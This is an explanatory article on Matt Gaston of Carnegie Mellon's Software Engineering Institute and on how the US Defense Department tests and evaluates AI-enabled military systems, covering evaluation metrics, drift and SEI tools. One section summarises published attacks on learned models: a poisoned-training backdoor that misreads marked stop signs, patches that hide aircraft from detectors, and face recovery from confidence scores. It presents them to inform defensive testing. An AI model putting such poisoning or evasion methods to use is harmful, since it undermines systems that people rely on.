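# Matt Gaston on Testing and Evaluating Military AI Systems

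## Gaston's role and how the Pentagon tests its systems

Matt Gaston is a computer scientist who directs the AI Division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The US Department of Defense funds the institute, and Gaston's division helps the department develop and use artificial intelligence. This work includes test and evaluation, which means running a system under set conditions and using the results to judge whether it is fit for its purpose. The department has long tested aircraft, radars and missiles this way. Gaston argued in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (2021), a talk at a national security workshop, that systems which learn their behaviour from data differ from ordinary software in ways that matter for testing.

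### Gaston's career

Gaston came to testing from research and development, and none of the posts in his Software Engineering Institute (SEI) biography was in a test organisation. The biography lists service in the US Air Force and ten years at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. He was technical director of the agency's Advanced Analysis Laboratory, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021). He then directed research for the Battle Management System Division at Viz, a business area of the defence contractor General Dynamics, and joined SEI in 2011. His publications are on complex networks, machine learning, multi-agent systems and operations research.

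At SEI he ran the Emerging Technology Center, which tried out new software technologies for the department and other agencies. In October 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, funded SEI to lead a national initiative in AI engineering, SEI's term for the discipline of building AI systems that are scalable, robust, secure and human-centred. In the press release, carried in AIwire's *Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), Gaston said that SEI was "leading a movement to advance this discipline". He did not mention testing, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, wrote that the work would help create a framework for testing AI.

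In July 2021 SEI turned the centre's AI work into a full division and put Gaston in charge. Paul Nielsen, the institute's director, compared the move to SEI's founding. The department had sponsored SEI in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to software, and Nielsen now wanted AI systems to become repeatable and reliable instead of one-off, hand-made products. Gaston still holds the post, and Capital Factory, a Texas start-up hub, listed him under that title as a speaker at a 2026 event.

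### SEI and its sponsor

SEI is a federally funded research and development centre. Under the federal procurement regulation *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, such a centre exists to meet a special long-term need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. A university, non-profit or company runs it. The government gives it more access than a normal contractor gets, including to sensitive and proprietary data. In return, the centre must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its access to compete with private firms.

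The sponsor funds the centre, monitors it and is responsible for how the government uses it. Carnegie Mellon University names the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering as SEI's sponsor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* reports that the Air Force awarded Carnegie Mellon the latest contract, worth $1.5 billion over five years, without competition.

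This arrangement gives Gaston closer knowledge of military AI projects than most academics could get. It also gives his institute a stake in the argument that AI needs a new engineering discipline with its own testing methods, because the government has already paid SEI to lead that discipline. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people outside SEI. SEI's publications also don't set government policy. According to a standard notice (Software Engineering Institute, 2023), the views are the authors' own and should not be taken as an official position unless other documents designate them as such.

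### How the department tests a conventional system

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) is the clearest outside account of the usual procedure. In it, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describes how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) has tested its aircraft and weapons for about seventy years.

The office that manages a programme starts by writing a test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the performance levels the system must reach, the criteria for judging it, and the points at which officials decide whether the programme continues.

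The next stage is developmental testing. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then how hardware and software work together. They look for faults and confirm that the design meets its technical specification and the contract. For an aircraft, the main concern at this stage is whether it is safe to fly. A system that fails goes back to the designers.

A system that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing. People representative of its eventual users operate it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can make them. The testers judge whether the system can accomplish its mission, whether forces can keep it working in the field, and whether it would survive there. An aircraft could meet every numerical requirement in its contract and still fail operational testing if, for example, crews cannot work its displays under pressure. A system that fails returns to developmental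 testing.

Once the system passes, the department clears it for use. Its managers declare "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit, rather than a test unit, can use it effectively. "Full operational capability" may come several years later, when the system can perform all its missions and the unit can maintain it. The committee wrote that both testing and development are complete at that point.

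Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose a contract calls for software that finds trucks in aerial photographs and gets at least 90% of an agreed set right. Software that scores 92% passes verification. It would still fail validation if the analysts who receive it mostly need to find trucks under camouflage netting and the agreed set included none. Developmental testing focuses more on verification and operational testing more on validation, but the two pairs of terms don't correspond exactly.

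### What the sequence takes for granted

The procedure works only if the programme office can specify what the system has to do, and set thresholds for it, before testing begins. For a radar, it can specify a target of a given size at a given range. The tested version must also be the one that troops receive, because if the software changes after the operational test, the result describes a product that is no longer in use. Finally, conditions at the test range must be close enough to those in the field for a pass to be evidence that the system will work there.

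Conventional programmes don't always fit this procedure either. The Air Force often keeps developing a system between the two declarations of capability, and aircraft get software updates. The procedure could handle these exceptions, but the committee thought that AI makes them the norm. It wrote that existing processes "were not designed to be applied" to AI and "consequently fail".

One of the committee's reasons is that an AI-enabled system, meaning one with at least one component that relies on AI, may have no final configuration to approve. Developers train a model, test it, deploy it, monitor it and retrain it as conditions change. Another reason is that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data, which the committee called "a certainty." It gave the example of a model that mislabels an object in an image because its training data included no such object, and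 the label then informs a decision about what to attack.

The committee agreed with a recommendation from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) that the department should operationally test each substantive AI update before fielding it in mission-critical or safety-critical systems, especially those that can lead to lethal effects. This "mini-OT" could take place in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the real system. The amount of testing would depend on how much had changed, and the committee expected later versions usually to need less.

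Retesting also requires noticing when a model has gone wrong, which is harder for a military than for a company. The aircraft or vehicle has to record its sensor data and what the model did with it, then send both to the engineers who retrain the model. Commercial products for this are mostly designed for a fast, constant network connection, which forward units often lack, especially in a war. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. One contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to imagery, had cut the time to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours by automating tests on data the vendors had not seen. But such tools, mostly for computer vision, measured the accuracy of a model by itself and not yet how the whole system behaved with the model inside it.

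The committee's use of the word "fail" rests heavily on briefings from test officials and companies, because it had little other evidence. A DOT&E official told it that the department had very few operational uses of AI, if any, and almost no earlier military studies of how to test it. The finding is therefore expert judgment from people close to the work, not a measured comparison of test programmes. The Academies' work is also not wholly separate from SEI, since Thomas Longstaff of SEI co-chaired the planning committee for a related National Academies workshop. Still, the operational testers had reached a similar view. In 2023, DOT&E's aims included pioneering the testing of weapon systems "built to change over time", which is nearly the opposite of a fixed configuration.

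The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are a type of software, so methods for testing them belong within the established methods for testing software. This position is partly compatible with the committee's, because it is still right to ask whether a learned model meets its specification and whether it serves its users. The committee objected to the order and timing of the tests, and to the idea that testing ends.

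In 2023 the committee also found that DOT&E had published no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) has since presented a guidebook on the subject and invited comments for a second version. The guidebook fills only part of the gap, because it covers the early and developmental stages and DOT&E is in charge of operational testing. Guidebooks are also companions to the department's instructions and manuals, which set out what is required.

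### The five principles of 2020

The department had committed itself to longer testing well before the Academies reported. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that had consulted for fifteen months. The same board had recommended that the department cultivate a field of AI engineering, and AIwire cites that recommendation among the reasons for SEI's national initiative. The official text, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, covers both combat and non-combat uses. In substance it runs:

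- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how it was developed and operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
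- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness are subject to testing and assurance within those uses "across their entire life-cycles".
- Governable: the department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can disengage or switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

Under the "reliable" principle, someone must still define a system's uses in advance and test it within them, as in the conventional procedure, but testing no longer stops when the department declares the system complete. The "governable" principle also supports continued testing, because someone must watch how a system behaves in service to know whether to switch it off. On paper, testing for as long as a system is in use was department policy more than a year before Gaston took over the AI Division, so he cannot have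 originated it. The principles do not specify how often to test, who should do it or what result should take a system out of service.

The department assigned its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the principles. The center's work later passed to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The announcement is now in a historical collection on the department's website, which carries a general warning that some material may be outdated. This alone does not show that the department has withdrawn the principles.

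### Gaston's public record on testing

Gaston has said little in public about testing. In 2020 he led a panel on AI engineering with Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the new head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The panel is listed in the programme as the Software Engineering Institute's *Advancing AI Engineering for Defense and National Security* (2020). In September 2021 he and his colleague Rachel Dzombak answered questions in a webcast by the Software Engineering Institute (2021) on why most AI deployments fail and how to build systems people can trust. He gave the workshop talk two months later, and it survives as slides. The topics of a half-hour podcast, the Software Engineering Institute's *Delivering Next-Generation AI Capabilities* (2025), include test and evaluation, hands-on experience of AI, and the government's partnerships with industry. His other remarks,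 in press releases, are about AI engineering in general.

SEI itself issued three white papers on AI engineering in 2021, and the one on robust and secure AI covers processes and tools for testing, according to Executive Gov's *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*. These are best read as the institute's position. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022), the SEI paper most directly about testing, argues that testers of machine learning rely on incomplete measures and too often work apart from the people who build and run the systems. Gaston is not among its six authors. The November 2021 slides remain the fullest first-hand evidence of his thinking on the subject.

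## The 2021 argument that learned systems need different tests

Gaston gave his talk at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre near Boston. His slides are mostly headings, short lists and other people's diagrams, so parts of his argument have to be inferred from what he placed together. He started with how learned systems differ from programmed ones, moved on to known failures, and then asked where testing fits when developers keep releasing new models.

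### Programmed and learned behaviour

Gaston set out the difference in two columns:

| Traditional software | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Analytical | Empirical |
| Explicit instructions from a programmer | Behaviour learned from data or experience |
| Reducible and decomposable | Opaque |
| Deterministic | Unpredictable |

A programmer might write software with a rule that warns a pilot when the aircraft drops below 500 feet. A tester can read that rule, try 499, 500 and 501 feet, and then reasonably expect the warning at 300 feet too, because the same line of code handles that altitude.

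To build software that finds trucks in aerial photographs, developers write a training procedure rather than code that describes trucks. The procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the software's output matches a set of labelled examples. A tester can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about which trucks the model will miss, so the testing has to be empirical, meaning that the tester shows the model photographs and counts its mistakes.

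Gaston still saw a need for the older methods. Under the columns he wrote that traditional software and system engineering are "critical to building reliable AI systems", but that there are "important differences and gaps". On a later slide he quoted a September 2021 paper on machine learning safety by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote that "we cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices". The word "exclusively" leaves room for the old practices.

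It is safer to treat the contrast as a view that SEI staff shared and Gaston presented, since there is no sign that he originated it. Dzombak's *AI Engineering* (2021) appeared a month before Gaston's talk and had the same subtitle, "Thinking through how to build AI better". Ozkaya (2021), in another division of SEI, took up the question in *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* Turri and colleagues repeated the contrast almost word for word in 2022.

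### What 74 incidents can show

"It is hard to get AI right," Gaston wrote, and his next slide gave a total of 74 incidents from a public database of AI failures. He credited the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The slide sorts the causes into three kinds of failure:

- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really intended.
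- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
- Assurance: people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

Turri and colleagues describe a case that fits the first category. Facebook wanted to help people connect, and it used time on the platform and interactions with posts as measures of that goal. Its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them. The algorithm would have passed verification because it increased both measures as designed, but it failed validation because they were poor measures of connection.

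The count of 74 is weak evidence that learned systems need different tests. It comes without the number of AI systems in use, so it gives no failure rate, and without a comparison with conventional software, which can also fail in all three ways. The Software Engineering Institute's publicity from April 2021 included an estimate that around 85% of AI projects never get from concept to implementation. That is also weak evidence, because a project can stall for lack of money or data however good its tests are.

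The categories are more useful than the total because each requires a different check. Testers can look for specification failures by asking users what they need, and for robustness failures by testing under unusual conditions. They can find assurance failures only by testing the monitoring and the off switch as well as the model.

### Where testing fits in the pipeline

Many commercial teams release software by continuous delivery: small, frequent updates with automated checks. For machine learning, a team trains several candidate models, compares them on data it held back from training, and packages the best one with the rest of the software. It then releases, monitors and retrains the model.

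Gaston showed a diagram of this kind from *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website. He put the question "Where is Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation?" above it. The same question and diagram appear on five slides in a row, with no written answer. He may have pointed to a different part of the pipeline each time, which would make his answer "everywhere", but the slides don't show whether he did.

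Gaston's colleagues, Turri among them, argued in writing that testing works best when it happens in every phase. They thought teams wrongly see testing as slow, when most of the lost time goes on fixing errors late. They also wrote that testers who receive only a finished model can't tell which biases or unusual cases to look for if they don't know where the training data came from. This is a practical problem for the Pentagon, where one organisation may build a model and another may test it.

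### Measuring more than accuracy

Gaston's example of a misleading score came from image segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel in a picture to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. He used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and credited the idea to Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. He named two metrics. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the area the model marked as a class with the area that really belongs to it:

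IoU = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For pedestrians, true positives are pedestrian pixels the model found, false positives are other pixels it marked as pedestrian, and false negatives are pedestrian pixels it missed.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Gaston's. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 show a pedestrian, and three models label it:

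| Model | Pedestrian pixels found | False pedestrian pixels | Pixel accuracy | Pedestrian IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 99.2% | 0.5 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Model A misses the pedestrian entirely but labels the other 9,900 pixels correctly, so its pixel accuracy is 99%. Model B labels 80 pedestrian pixels correctly, misses 20, and adds 60 false ones. Its 80 errors give it a pixel accuracy of 99.2%, and its IoU is 80 ÷ (80 + 60 + 20) = 0.5. The two models differ by only 0.2 percentage points in pixel accuracy, although Model B might be useful and Model A would be dangerous in a car.

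IoU doesn't determine which model is better either. Model C makes no false marks but misses half the pedestrian, and its IoU is the same as B's. The better model depends on the job. Turri and colleagues give a military example, software that detects vehicles from above. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm someone making urgent decisions. In longer surveillance, there is more time to check each alarm, so missed vehicles are the bigger concern. The same model could therefore be good enough for one mission but not the other.

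An average can also hide which people the errors affect. Turri and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model's accuracy was similar across racial groups, but Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled future reoffenders.

Gaston then listed what a team needs to weigh up:

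- accuracy at the task
- the business or mission case
- robustness
- the computing cost of training the model
- the computing cost of inference, meaning each use of the trained model
- the form in which it is deployed, including cost, size, weight and power
- risk, threat and resilience
- interpretability and explainability, meaning how far people can understand its output

The list ends in an ellipsis, so he didn't mean it to be complete. A later slide shows both OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months and the Black Hornet Nano, a military drone that fits in a hand. These demands can be far apart, since a drone that small cannot carry the computer that a large model needs.

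Some of these goals conflict. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards agency NIST, states that developers cannot maximise every desirable quality at once, such as both accuracy and resistance to attack. The Pentagon is used to trade-offs in hardware, such as between an aircraft's range and its payload. But developers can shift the balance in a learned model each time they retrain it, so an old test result may no longer reflect the current balance.

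Turri and colleagues turned the general point into six questions for a test team. The questions cover what the test is for, what practical obstacles it faces, where the biggest risks are, what the metrics mean, how to deal with scale and complexity, and how to look for bias and other unintended behaviour. The researchers acknowledged that, in the abstract, many of these questions are not unique to AI.

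### Calibration and justified confidence

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, often reporting a confidence with each answer. Gaston defined classifier calibration as the ability to produce confidences that reflect how likely each answer is to be correct.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 700 of them are right. A well-calibrated model would have got about 900 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had reported 70% confidence on the same answers, it would have been well calibrated but wrong just as often. An analyst who double-checks only answers below 80% confidence would then have checked all of them, instead of checking none and passing on 300 mistakes.

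Gaston's diagram separates the training set from real-world data and "data in the wild". He wrote that the right metrics can evaluate calibration in ways closer to actual use, and cited forthcoming work by his colleague Eric Heim. This implies that good calibration on familiar data may not carry over to the field. Turri and colleagues, including Heim, added that developers often don't verify confidence scores, and wanted them to do so before deployment.

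Commanders and operators have to decide how much confidence to place in a model, which is a separate question from whether the model's own confidence is calibrated. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called its chapter on this "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems". Roughly, justified confidence is confidence that the evidence supports. Gaston reproduced the chapter's five headings on a slide: robust and reliable AI, human-AI integration and teaming, testing (including verification and validation), leadership, and accountability and governance. Testing is one of the five, so a good test score would not be enough. The slide doesn't include Gaston's view on how much weight each should get.

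### The three pillars of AI engineering

SEI's answer to these problems has three pillars, which Gaston traced to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defence and national security. Scalable AI is about handling the size, speed and complexity of a mission. Robust and secure AI, where SEI places testing, is about working reliably under uncertainty or threat. Human-centred AI is about designing systems to work with and for people, which includes noticing when the context of use has changed. For this pillar, Gaston also showed the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines for responsible AI and a checklist to pair with ethical principles like the Pentagon's five.

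The reference list in Turri and colleagues names Gaston as one of seven authors of *Human-Centered AI*, SEI's white paper on that pillar. Carnegie Mellon University's *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022) dates the paper to June 2021. Turri and colleagues cite it for the advice that teams should keep asking what they are doing, why, and for whom, and ExecutiveGov (2021) lists critical oversight among its focus areas. Gaston therefore shares responsibility for the paper's call for continuing oversight, but this doesn't show that he also wrote the robust and secure paper, the one that covers testing.

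### Learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing

Gaston used a scheme from his SEI colleague Nathan VanHoudnos and others to divide attacks on learned systems into three types, and he gave a published example of each.

An attacker can make a model learn the wrong thing by tampering with its training data. In a 2017 experiment by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, a model read ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small added mark as a speed limit sign. An attacker can also make a sound model do the wrong thing by changing what it sees. Ajaya Adhikari and colleagues showed in 2020 that patterned patches could hide aircraft from software that searches aerial images. Finally, an attacker can make a model reveal the wrong thing. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition model using the confidence scores it reported.

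All three attacks can work on a highly accurate model. A test set of ordinary stop signs doesn't include the attacker's mark, and a set of ordinary aircraft doesn't include the patches. A model that leaks faces can still identify everyone correctly. Testers therefore have to attack the model themselves. Hoffman (2021) made the related point in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that network defense software has to work under sustained attack without constant human supervision.

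According to Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, models that resist poisoned data and deceptive inputs often reveal more about their training data, and protecting that data can make models easier to deceive. Testers who check each kind of attack separately could miss this tradeoff.

*Odyssey* (2021), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argues that attacks on machine learning have the same few kinds of consequences as attacks on ordinary software. Security testers need new ways to look for the flaws, but they can keep much of their existing way of judging harm.

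### Is machine learning really unrepeatable?

The last row of Gaston's table, which contrasts "deterministic" with "unpredictable", has drawn the most direct challenge, from within SEI. In the title of a post on the institute's blog about buying and testing learned systems, Mellinger, Justice and colleagues called the non-reproducibility and randomness of machine learning a "myth". In the summary they made a weaker claim, accepting that machine learning has a reproducibility challenge and promising configurations that reduce it. They did not present the post as a reply to Gaston.

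Part of the disagreement is over what "reproducible" means. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, found that researchers often leave the term unclear, and sorted the work on it into eight areas. The two meanings that matter most to a tester are that the same trained model gives the same output for the same input, and that training again with the same data and code produces the same model.

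The "myth" charge is largely right under the first meaning. A trained classifier is a fixed set of numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic. If engineers also fix the software, the hardware and any random settings, they can usually get the same answer each time for the same input.

Training is harder to repeat exactly because it typically starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order. Graphics chips can also add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which 16 identical training runs of a small network, LeNet5, gave accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. That range overstates the practical problem, because any tester would reject a model that is right 8.6% of the time. But Coakley (2024), in *ML Reproducibility*,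 reports differences of up to 10.8% between identical runs even after researchers removed the weak models.

Engineers can reduce this variation, but Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) found drawbacks in many of the available methods, some of which are too intrusive. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners that Coakley cites, 31.9% did not know that results varied between runs and another 21.8% were unsure. A contract could address much of this problem by requiring the supplier to deliver the exact model that passed the test, with a record of its software and settings, though a retrained model would still need its own test.

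"Deterministic" is the weakest entry in Gaston's table, but a deterministic model can still be unpredictable. It can give the same wrong answer every time, even if nobody could have foreseen that answer. Turri and colleagues say that a system may handle one input as expected and then fail on a similar one. Fixing the random settings doesn't prevent this.

Another objection is that military testers are used to systems that don't behave the same way twice. Missiles miss and radars fail to detect targets, so testers run repeated trials and report a range. If a missile hits 18 targets out of 20, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Testers also use design of experiments, a method of choosing test conditions to show which factors affect the result in a limited number of trials. The abbreviations in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's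 *WRT 1071 Executive Summary and Report v2.0* (2024), a defence acquisition study, include both design of experiments and the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of attacking neural networks, which is slight evidence that the two kinds of testing are already being combined.

These statistics work for learned models too, as long as the trials resemble the conditions of use and the testers know which factors to vary. Missile testers know from physics to vary range, speed and weather, but the important factor for a learned model may be one that nobody thought of. Turri and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them. It scored well until someone showed it a cow in a new setting. A tester who varied the breed, distance and light but always showed cows on grass could have run thousands of trials and reported a narrow interval around a high score that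 would not hold in other settings.

This is why "opaque" is easier to defend than the rest of the contrast. Exhaustive testing is impossible for most ordinary software as well. For example, a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has more possible inputs than anyone could try. Programmers deal with this by splitting the program into parts and testing each branch, as with the altitude warning. A neural network has no branch for "cow" that a tester could check separately. Researchers can examine its training data and probe which features affect its output. Turri and colleagues recommend both, but neither gives the same assurance as reading a rule.

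Older engineering methods remain useful around the model, as Gaston said they would. Turri and colleagues note that the code in an AI system still needs ordinary checks for bugs, which software developers can do. More recently, the Software Engineering Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* lists a post by David Schulker and colleagues on applying System Theoretic Process Analysis to AI. Safety engineers developed that method for complex systems in general. Testers can use it to look for hazards in how a system's parts and its operators control one another, without being able to explain what goes on inside the model.

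## Testing over a system's whole life: SEI's tools and Pentagon partnerships from 2021

A model can pass its acceptance test and then fall below the required standard without anyone changing it. In an invented example, a contract requires 93% accuracy from a model that looks for vehicles in aerial images. The model gets 97% of day images and 87% of night images right. The test set is 80% day images, so the model scores 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 87% = 95% and passes. The unit that then uses it takes 70% of its images at night, so accuracy in the field is 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 87% = 90%.

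This is an example of data drift, in which the data a fielded model receives comes to differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. The model meets the requirement only while night images make up 40% or less of the total. The acceptance test gave a single average, so nobody learned about that limit. The testers could have scored day and night images separately, and the unit could have tracked how many night images it was processing. Both checks are part of continuous evaluation, which is testing that runs from the first requirements through development and fielding until the military retires the system.

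The Pentagon's operational testers had accepted the need for this by 2023, when DOT&E listed monitoring drift in deployed models among the important tasks. Two years earlier, Gaston had listed monitoring on a slide of needs that AI engineering should meet. Other people at SEI and in the Army designed the tools.

### Negotiating and testing with MLTE

SEI's method for continuous evaluation is called Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"). SEI built it with the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, also in Pittsburgh. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a process for teams to follow, together with a free software library for recording what they agree on and what they find. The paper's six authors include Grace Lewis of SEI but not Gaston.

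Lewis had already studied how AI projects fail when the people involved make conflicting assumptions. In *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis (2024) identifies a lack of test cases and test data as one of the largest sources of trouble. Developers had no requirements to test against, and the software engineers who received their models did not know how to test them. Maffey and colleagues give the example of a model that is accurate enough but answers too slowly for the system that needs it.

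MLTE has five steps:

1. The developers meet the system's owners and other interested people to agree on accuracy goals and how to measure them.
2. The developers test the model against those goals, change it and test again until it does better than an agreed baseline. This is internal model testing.
3. Both groups meet again to agree on what else the system needs from the model, such as robustness, fairness or a limit on computing costs.
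4. The developers collect evidence on each of these requirements. This is system-dependent model testing, which judges the model in the context of the system that will contain it.
5. The software combines the requirements and the evidence into a report for the people who will integrate and maintain the model.

There are two negotiations because performance goals often change during the first experiments. A team that fixed every requirement at the start would be guessing what the model could do.

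In the fourth step, the team breaks each requirement into parts that a computer can check. A "property" is a quality the model must have, a "measurement" is a way of assessing it, and a "validator" compares the result with an acceptable range. For the vehicle model, the property could be robustness to darkness, the measurement could be accuracy on night images, and the validator could require at least 93%. The model would score 87% and fail before any unit received it. The library stores the results, so the team can run the same checks again after retraining the model.

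This works only if someone at the negotiation thinks of night images. By 2024, MLTE included a "negotiation card" for recording agreements and a catalogue of reusable test cases. The catalogue should help, because a team that has never worked with night images could find a test from a team that has, but it won't include tests for problems that nobody has met.

There is little public evidence on how well MLTE works. In 2023 Maffey and colleagues had not completed an empirical evaluation, and planned to interview organisations about how they tested and whether MLTE would fit. A year later Lewis reported that the Army center, which had helped to build MLTE, was using it "with very positive feedback and results", but gave no figures. The Software Engineering Institute (2025) still described MLTE as a new tool when researchers from both organisations discussed it on a podcast. The Army's use shows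 that a real development team can work with MLTE, but not that teams using it catch more faults than teams with an ordinary test plan.

Lewis also proposed an extension called Continuum to address the gaps between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Separate organisations run these stages and often pass on little information. If a system fails its operational test because of a fault in the model, the work goes back through the earlier stages and the delays add up. Under Continuum, the contractor would hand over its tests along with the model. Government testers could rerun them, add their own, and use the results to decide where to focus the operational test.

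Lewis's measure of success was the time between the end of developmental testing and the end of operational testing. A shorter time would be good if it came from fewer faults in the models, but testers could also shorten it by running an easier operational test. Interpreting the measure would therefore also require the number of faults that units find after fielding.

### Simulating and detecting drift with Portend

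MLTE's process ends with a report, so someone still has to notice if the data change later, which is known as drift. Accuracy is hard to track in the field because nobody has labelled the new images with the right answers. Developers use SEI's Portend tool to simulate drift before fielding and to choose signals that could reveal it afterwards. Lewis lists a 2022 paper on an earlier SEI project, Augur, described in the paper's subtitle as a step towards realistic drift detection.

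With the vehicle model, developers could make test sets with increasing shares of night images. They would find that accuracy drops by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in that share and reaches the 93% limit when the share is 40%. They would then look for something the fielded system can measure without labels, such as each image's brightness, and set an alarm for when too many images are dark.

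The alarm would show that the images had changed, but not that the model was getting them wrong. It could go off over dark images that the model handles well, or stay silent while accuracy fell, for example if an enemy painted its vehicles in a new pattern that did not affect brightness. Simulated drift covers only the changes developers thought to simulate, so units would still need to send back some field images for people to label. The National Academies committee found that this is difficult over a poor military network.

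### The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines

SEI staff also helped write testing into the Pentagon's ethics guidance. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which awards prototype contracts for commercial technology, published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021 to apply the department's five ethical principles to actual projects. Over 18 months, DIU had worked with SEI researchers and consulted companies, officials and academics, according to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. DIU intended the guidelines specifically for its own programmes.

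Gaston's slide on the guidelines lists three authors from DIU and two from SEI, Carol Smith and Alex Van Deusen. Smith and Van Deusen worked in SEI's AI Division (Software Engineering Institute, 2022), so members of Gaston's staff helped write the guidelines, but he was not an author.

The guidelines are worksheets for three phases. In planning, a team defines the task, chooses measures of success and considers who could be harmed if the system goes wrong. In development, it works out how to check the system's outputs, monitor its performance and audit it. In deployment, it continuously validates the system and assesses harms, according to FinTech Global's *Operationalising ethical AI*. A team working on the vehicle model would have to define its use during planning, then check during deployment whether the unit was still using it that way. That check should reveal a shift from day to night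 missions.

Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022. Each worksheet took roughly two to six hours, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, and some companies first sent answers too short to assess. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because doing so might reveal commercial secrets. DIU promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the company's metrics instead of its source code, which resolved the concern. Some companies were also unsure whether the guidelines were law. They are not, but a contract can require a company to follow them.

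In 2022 the Pentagon had a policy of testing AI throughout its life, and worksheets for doing it, but testing was weakest in the deployment phase. The department often had neither the staff nor the tools to monitor a company's model, so it relied on the company to monitor itself. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as the Defense Innovation Unit knew, nobody in the defence enterprise had yet audited an AI system after deployment. The unit recommended shared monitoring tools, ideally at little or no cost to each programme.

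DIU also saw a correlation between how well companies understood responsible AI and how well they performed overall. This is weak evidence that the guidelines improved anything, because there were only 11 companies and DIU was judging its own programme. Companies with better engineers may be better at both.

VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) reported criticism that the guidelines did not address autonomous weapons. A co-author acknowledged that the guidelines were not a cure-all. SEI's next large project on testing covered autonomous weapons.

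### CaTE and calibrated trust

In 2023 SEI and its sponsor, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* reported shortly before the launch that about $20 million had been set aside for the pilot. Kimberly Sablon, the official in charge, wanted researchers and testers to agree on a standard way of producing evidence that an AI system is safe to rely on. She also wanted companies to know which standards they had to meet.

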